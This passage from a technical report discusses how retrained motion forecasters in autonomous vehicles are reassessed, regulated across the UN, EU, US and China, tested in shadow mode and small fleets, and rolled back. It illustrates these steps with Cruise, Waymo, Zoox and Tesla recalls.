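Picardi and colleagues describe current practice as a full new assessment and a new safety case after every retraining. The best argument for this is that nobody can reliably predict which behaviours a small change in the data will affect, so a developer who repeats only the tests that seem relevant may skip one that the updated model would fail. Even retraining with a different random seed changes which cases a model gets wrong. Freezing part of a model offers limited reassurance, because changes to the features that the frozen part receives can still make its forecasts worse.

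Picardi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the work should match the scale of the change. If engineers add a new subclass of object, for instance, they would have to justify its labels but might not need to reassess the old data. The strongest argument for this is that delay is also a safety risk. If each assessment takes three months, a forecaster with a known weakness at short ramps stays in service for three more months. Developers may also bundle many changes into one release, which makes a new fault harder to trace.

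However, their proposal is conceptual, with no experiment, and considers only retraining away from the vehicle. They also admit that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally, as models do in many of the less resource-intensive updates.

Research on formal verification gives partial evidence about whether earlier safety checks can be reused after an update. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists several methods that reuse earlier verification work when a network changes. But *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that, for image classifiers, reusing parts of a proof sometimes slowed verification even when the new questions were about the same, unchanged network. A stored proof helps only if the network's internal signals stay within the ranges it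 covers, and retraining can move them outside those ranges.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because much of a safety case does not depend on the model's parameters. Braking tests, the hazard analysis and label checks on old recordings can remain valid after retraining, provided their assumptions still hold. Tests whose results depend on the parameters should be rerun on the updated model. Software can repeat most of them, so there is little reason to risk reusing old scores.

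Road driving is the hard case, because it is slow and expensive to repeat. The old version's record can count towards the new one if the developer can limit the number of new failures:

$$P(\text{new fails})\le P(\text{old fails})+P(\text{old passes and new fails})$$

Suppose the old version has driven 3 million kilometres without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its serious failure rate is below one per million kilometres with 95% confidence. The developer then simulates the new version on another 3 million kilometres of recorded driving and finds no serious failure that the old version avoids. The rate of such new failures is therefore also below one per million kilometres with 95% confidence. Adding the two limits puts the new version's serious failure rate below two per million kilometres, with at least 90% confidence.

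The new version still needs millions of kilometres of testing, but a data centre can simulate them far faster than a fleet can drive them. If both versions lead the planner to exactly the same actions throughout a recording, the recorded outcome applies to the new version without a simulation. The argument fails if simulated road users compensate for the vehicle's mistakes more than real ones would, or if the new version will operate in a city where the old one never drove. In either case, the developer needs new evidence from the road.

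## Approving, releasing and withdrawing an update

The law determines who must accept a safety case, and whether they must do so before or after the update is deployed. In the European Union, an authority must approve a driving system before the manufacturer can sell vehicles with it, and later changes may also need the authority's agreement. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong. In both places, the operator chooses how many vehicles get the new version first and when to withdraw it.

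### Regulation 156 and the update process

UN vehicle regulations apply in countries that have joined a 1958 agreement and adopted them. The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan are parties to it, but the United States and China are not. In Regulation 156, the UN (2021) sets rules for vehicle software updates of every kind. They don't specify how well a forecaster must perform. Instead, the manufacturer needs a software update management system, a set of processes that an authority assesses and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer has to establish and record:

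- whether the update affects any system that needed approval
- whether it adds or alters functions compared with the approved vehicle
- whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle
- whether it affects other systems that the vehicle needs to operate safely

The manufacturer must also record whether it sought approval for the update and confirm that the update passed its verification and validation.

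The hardest of these questions for a retrained forecaster is whether the old test results still count. Suppose an authority watched the approved vehicle respond to 20 cut-ins on a test track. An update that changes only the forecaster's parameters can change those responses, so the safer reading is that the 20 results don't count until someone repeats the tests. The manufacturer could argue that they still count because the vehicle has the same sensors and functions. The regulation leaves that first judgement to the manufacturer, so an authority may approve the process and never examine a particular update.

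Regulation 156 has no specific rule on models that learn in service. It does not ban such learning, but its requirements are hard to reconcile with it. The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and a vehicle that adjusts its own forecaster installs no package. However, the manufacturer must be able to identify every version uniquely, with data such as a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. For vehicles with a software identification number, the manufacturer must also be able to check that the installed software matches the registered version. If a vehicle changes a single parameter, the hash of its parameter file no longer matches. A manufacturer could store the adapted parameters as temporary data instead, but then nobody would have assessed the version in use.

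The regulation also has a revised version, called the 01 series of amendments. Manufacturers may have to change their management systems to meet it, according to *UN R156* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One text, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 agreement. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and it takes effect only through national law.

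Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The two texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits forecasters, because no short list of track tests could reveal which rare merges an update has made worse. This reliance also means a weak safety case could be accepted if the assessor doesn't know to ask for evidence such as a list of pass-to-fail cases.

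The new rules appear to exclude learning on the road. The law firm Bennett Jones advises in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that a driving system "cannot rely on self-modifying, real-time learning systems". A document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, takes the same position and says that retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and have assessed again before releasing it under Regulation 156.

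Developers could still use replay, gradient projection and the other methods they run in a data centre. Methods such as T4P, which change the forecaster during a drive, would not be allowed to influence the planner. A shadow copy that learns in the background and writes only to a log should be acceptable, because the driving does not rely on it. Adaptive safety margins are harder to classify, but an authority could reasonably treat them as ordinary control rather than learning, because engineers fix the adjustment rule in advance and can test the vehicle at both ends of the permitted range. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a guidance document with examples that is in preparation. That document would be a suitable place to settle such questions.

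### EU approval and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in the EU. The manufacturer submits its safety concept and evidence, and the authority then checks the documents, carries out or witnesses tests, and observes the vehicle in real driving. The system must show "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, including vehicles that cut in. This requirement comes close to regulating the forecaster itself. An update that makes the system recognise cut-ins later therefore affects something the authority approved, even if the list of functions hasn't changed.

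Updates must comply with Regulation 156, which the EU has also added to its whole-vehicle approval requirements. Under the general approval law, Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer must tell the authority about any change to the details recorded in the approval, and the authority decides whether new tests are needed. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system. An authority must withdraw that certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer doesn't address immediately, and the vehicle may then lose its approval too.

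The rules also require the vehicle to log events such as collisions and the start of emergency manoeuvres, and to identify the software version in use in each entry. This helps anyone investigating a bad update. If engineers also record how far each version has driven, they can calculate its number of emergency manoeuvres per kilometre.

The Commission's regulation does not prohibit learning in service. It requires the manufacturer to document the data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented", and the manufacturer must still identify the software version. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change these points. Its main purpose was to prepare for unlimited sales of self-parking vehicles. Driverless vehicles for other uses are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year, which also limits how many vehicles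 one bad update can reach.

Few provisions of the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply directly to AI in products that need approval under these vehicle rules. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. One of those requirements is that developers of systems that continue to learn after sale reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, the feedback loop in the earlier example of a vehicle that always brakes for merging cars. This requirement will not bind the maker of a forecaster unless the Commission writes it into vehicle law.

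### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. As of March 2026, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Federal law therefore neither requires approval of a new forecaster nor prohibits one that learns on the road. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), may eventually draw on the UN text. It has asked the public how the draft could relate to future American rules (NHTSA, 2026).

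States can restrict driving on their roads. California requires permits for driverless vehicles. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Such a suspension stops the whole service, regardless of which software version caused the problem.

The main federal tool is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. A software repair is usually another update, which the company has often finished installing by the time it files the report. The company does not need NHTSA's approval first, but NHTSA can investigate if the repair seems inadequate. NHTSA also collects crash reports from operators, a programme that NHTSA (2026) has asked to renew for three years in a reduced form.

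Learning on the road would be legal under this system, but it would complicate recalls. A recall report has to identify the affected vehicles and describe the defect. If 1,000 vehicles had each adapted their own forecaster, the company might have to test 1,000 sets of parameters to find the faulty ones.

### China's rules on over-the-air updates

China controls updates more directly. In 2021, its industry ministry barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. A February 2025 notice from the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of updates in general. Manufacturers must file an update before releasing it, and one that repairs a defect counts as a recall, which the market regulator oversees.

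On 30 July 2026, China published its first mandatory standard for systems that drive without constant human supervision (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, 2026). The standard sets technical requirements for the driving itself. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

These rules leave little room for a forecaster that changes itself during a drive, because the manufacturer could not file or seek approval for changes it doesn't know about in advance. Training in a data centre fits the rules, but frequent small updates would mean frequent filings, so companies have a reason to combine several changes in one release. If vehicles drive worse after that release, engineers have more possible causes to check.

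### Running the new version silently

An operator can test the new forecaster in real traffic before it controls anything. In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new version runs in the background like the shadow copy described earlier, but its parameters stay fixed. Engineers look for cases where the deployed version was right and the new one was wrong.

Suppose 100 vehicles each drive 300 kilometres a day and meet one dangerous cut-in per 1,000 kilometres. In ten days they would record 300 cut-ins. If the new version recognises all 300 in time, then by the rule of three its share of late forecasts is below 1% with 95% confidence, which would meet the requirement in the earlier safety-case example. A hazard 100 times as rare would occur only about three times in those ten days, which is far too few to support a similar conclusion.

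At Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, explained how it had trained a network to forecast cut-ins. Cars in the fleet sent in recordings of other cars changing lanes in front of them, and the later part of each recording supplied the label. Tesla then ran the trained network silently in customers' cars, collected both the cut-ins it missed and the ones it wrongly predicted, and trained it again. The network began to influence driving only after several rounds of this. Checking for both kinds of mistake is more useful than measuring an average displacement error. But Karpathy did not give the error rates or the threshold for switching the network on, or explain whether Tesla checked for cut-ins that an earlier version had recognised and the new one missed.

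Silent running has the same basic weakness as an open-loop test. If the new forecaster would have made the vehicle brake, the test can't show how the car behind would have responded. The operator can reduce this problem by running a second copy of the planner on the new forecasts and logging its first action at each moment. This reveals needless and missed braking, but not what would have happened next.

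### A small fleet first

In the next stage, the new version controls a few vehicles while the rest keep the old one. The two groups should drive in the same area on the same days, with vehicles assigned at random. Otherwise the effect of a week of snow, or of a route past several schools, could be mistaken for an effect of the update.

A small fleet can't measure serious collisions. Suppose 50 vehicles drive 300 kilometres a day for two weeks, or 210,000 kilometres in total. If the old version has one serious collision per million kilometres and the update doubles that rate, the expected number is 0.42, and the chance of seeing none at all is

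$$e^{-0.42}\approx 66\%$$

Hard braking is more informative. At one event per 500 kilometres, a control group of the same size on the old version would have about 420 events. If the update raises the rate by 20%, the new group would have about 504. The difference of 84 is about 2.8 times the standard deviation expected by chance (√(420 + 504) ≈ 30), if the events are independent. Engineers would still have to check the recordings, because some of the extra braking might be for hazards that the old version missed.

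The operator also needs to decide in advance what will stop the release. Some events should stop it at once, such as a collision that the old version avoids when engineers replay the scene in simulation. When the decision depends on the rate of an event, the operator has to allow for repeated checking. If it tests each day's data separately and stops whenever a result has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, a harmless update has a 51% chance of triggering at least one stop in 14 days (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A daily limit of 0.36% would reduce this to about 5% but delay the response to a real fault. A temporary pause does little harm compared with a collision, so an operator can reasonably accept a fair number of false stops.

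If the first group does well, the operator expands the release in steps. With 2,000 vehicles, two weeks of driving would produce about eight serious collisions at the old rate and 17 if the update doubled that rate. By then the whole fleet is running the update, so the operator has to use more common events to catch what problems it can in the earlier stages.

Operators disclose little about how they release updates. Waymo has often let its employees ride in a new area or on motorways before opening the service to the public, but this staged opening of a service doesn't show how a new software version spreads through vehicles already carrying passengers. The company's published safety methods don't give the size of the first group, the length of each stage or the rates that would stop a release. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a first stage was large enough to reveal the faults it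 was meant to find.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

Regulation 156 requires that a vehicle can return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, after an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. The rule doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the forecaster's predictions worse, for example on short ramps. The operator has to build its own way to withdraw such an update.

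An operator that withdraws an update has to restore the old forecaster together with everything that engineers tuned to it. The forecaster in the earlier example placed merging cars 3 metres too close, and when an update removed that bias, the planner's margin had to rise from 2 metres to 5. If the operator then restores only the old forecaster, the real gap averages 8 metres, and the vehicle will brake far too often. Monitor thresholds and conformal margins also have to be restored with the forecaster. The simplest solution is to store the forecaster, planner settings, thresholds and margins as one package and always restore the whole package.

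Rolling back an update does not help if the old version has the same fault. It can be dangerous if the fleet has since expanded into a city that was not in the old version's training data. In either case, the operator has to restrict where or how the vehicles drive until a fix is ready.

### Collisions after a wrong forecast

Four US recalls show how a wrong forecast can lead to a collision. The descriptions below come from the companies' recall reports to NHTSA and public statements.

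On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began a left turn across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching in a lane for buses and right turns, at about 64 km/h in a 40 km/h zone. Cruise's software forecast that this car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car, and the planner braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other car went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. People in both cars were treated for minor injuries.

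The forecast was plausible, given the lane that the other car was in. But once the Cruise car was in the junction, it needed to stop if the other car turned and clear the junction if it didn't, so no single first move suited both likely paths. A contingency planner's best chance would have been to wait before starting its own turn. After the crash, Cruise temporarily stopped its vehicles from making such turns. Rollback would not have helped, because the fault was in the version already in service.

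In the second Cruise collision, on 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a bus with two sections joined by a flexible connection pulled out ahead of a Cruise car. The software had recognised both sections, but after the rear section hid the front one, the software kept forecasting the motion of the whole bus from the front section, even though the rear section was in plain view and slowing down. The planner braked too late, and the car hit the back of the bus at about 16 km/h. Nobody was hurt. An independent check based on the measured position of the rear section might have prevented the collision, but only if it did not use the same faulty model of the bus.

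On 11 December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix encountered a truck towing a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. The planner chose a path that the pickup then occupied, and the vehicle hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

The second collision shows a risk that is smaller with human drivers. Every vehicle with the same version is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so one collision is a warning about the whole fleet. An operator could tell nearby vehicles to keep away from the place or object involved even before anyone understands the cause.

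In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi approached a car that was coming from the side of the road. The software forecast that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right to avoid it, but the car stopped. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit it, causing minor damage and no injuries. As in the first Cruise case, an action that suited the forecast path led to a collision when the other vehicle did not follow that path. Zoox suspended driverless service while it investigated.

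The companies repaired all four faults with software, at very different speeds:

| Case | Vehicles recalled | Time from collision to completed repair | How the company described its check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 33 days | The situation would not recur |
| Cruise, bus | 300 | 2 days | The collision would not recur, and a search found no similar ones |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 32 days | Tested and validated before release |
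| Zoox, car from the side | 270 | Under a month | Safety review during the suspension |

Each repair was also an update, so it could have made other forecasts worse. Two days is enough to test a new version on thousands of simulated scenes, but not to run it silently for long or try it on a small fleet. Waymo began installing its repair after nine days and took another 23 to finish, which would have left time for a staged release, although the company didn't describe the stages. But until Waymo finished, vehicles still without the repair could have hit another towed pickup. How quickly an operator should release a repair depends on how often the hazard occurs and whether the operator can avoid it in the meantime.

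None of the companies published how many scenes they tested, the results, or how many scenes went from pass to fail. Their statements are credible, since replaying one recorded collision is easy, but they provide almost no evidence about what else the updates changed.

### An update that made cars brake for no reason

A Tesla update introduced a fault in October 2021. On 23 October, the company sent customers in its early-access programme version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking.

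According to Tesla's recall report, the update had introduced a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer, which could occur when the car came out of certain standby modes. Some of the neural networks that process video then ran less regularly than they should have, and the software could estimate negative speeds for nearby vehicles. Automatic emergency braking then activated when there was no danger.

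Such an error can make a constant gap look like an imminent collision. In an invented example, a Tesla is 30 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. If the software estimates the other car's speed as −5 metres per second, the gap appears to be closing at 30 metres per second, with a collision one second away. Any forecaster given this speed would also predict a collision, however well trained.

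Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it and returned others to an earlier version within about a day. It began sending out a corrected version on 25 October. By 29 October, more than 99.8% of the 11,704 recalled cars had it, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The rollback worked well, but the first stage of the release was large. If Tesla had started with 500 of those cars, it would have exposed about 4% as many drivers to the fault, and the reports would probably still have arrived within a day or two. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, defended the public test by saying that internal testing couldn't cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. That is a good reason to start with a small fleet, but not to release an update to thousands of customers overnight. Simulations that replay recordings in a data centre also never wake a car from standby,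 so developers have to test new software on the vehicle's own computer, including how it starts up.

### Finding out when an error began

Tesla identified the release that introduced its fault, but the companies behind the four forecasting recalls described all software before the repair as faulty, without saying which version introduced the error. The most natural explanation is that these forecasters had never learned to handle the situation. A pickup facing backwards at an angle across two lanes is probably rare in anyone's training data. But the evidence doesn't rule out forgetting, since an earlier version of Cruise's software might have forecast the bus correctly and then lost that ability in later training.

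The company could find out by running its archived versions on the recording of the collision:

| Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, in service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Present from the start |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Introduced with version 3 |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Introduced with version 2 and missed since |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Repaired once, then lost again, or close to the limit |

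A small change in the other car's speed could alter the result from a single recording, so engineers should vary the scene slightly and compare how often each version of the forecaster fails. They also need to run each version with its own planner settings, because a change in the planner could be responsible for the failure. If an update introduced the error, the release tests need fixing as well as the forecaster.

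Public filings about a collision don't include the probabilities the forecaster gave to each path, so a reader can't tell whether the correct path was missing from the forecast or the planner ignored it. Adding missing examples to the training data would address the first problem, but the second would require a different planner. The filings also leave out how many near misses came before the collision.

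These five recalls also cannot show how often updates cause harm, because a regression that engineers find during silent running or in a small fleet may never lead to a recall, and one that causes slightly more braking may never count as a defect. Regulators could learn much more if recall reports named the first affected version and gave the repaired version's results on cases that the previous version had passed. Manufacturers subject to Regulation 156 already have to record their software versions, but to establish these details years later, they would also have to keep the old versions in working form.
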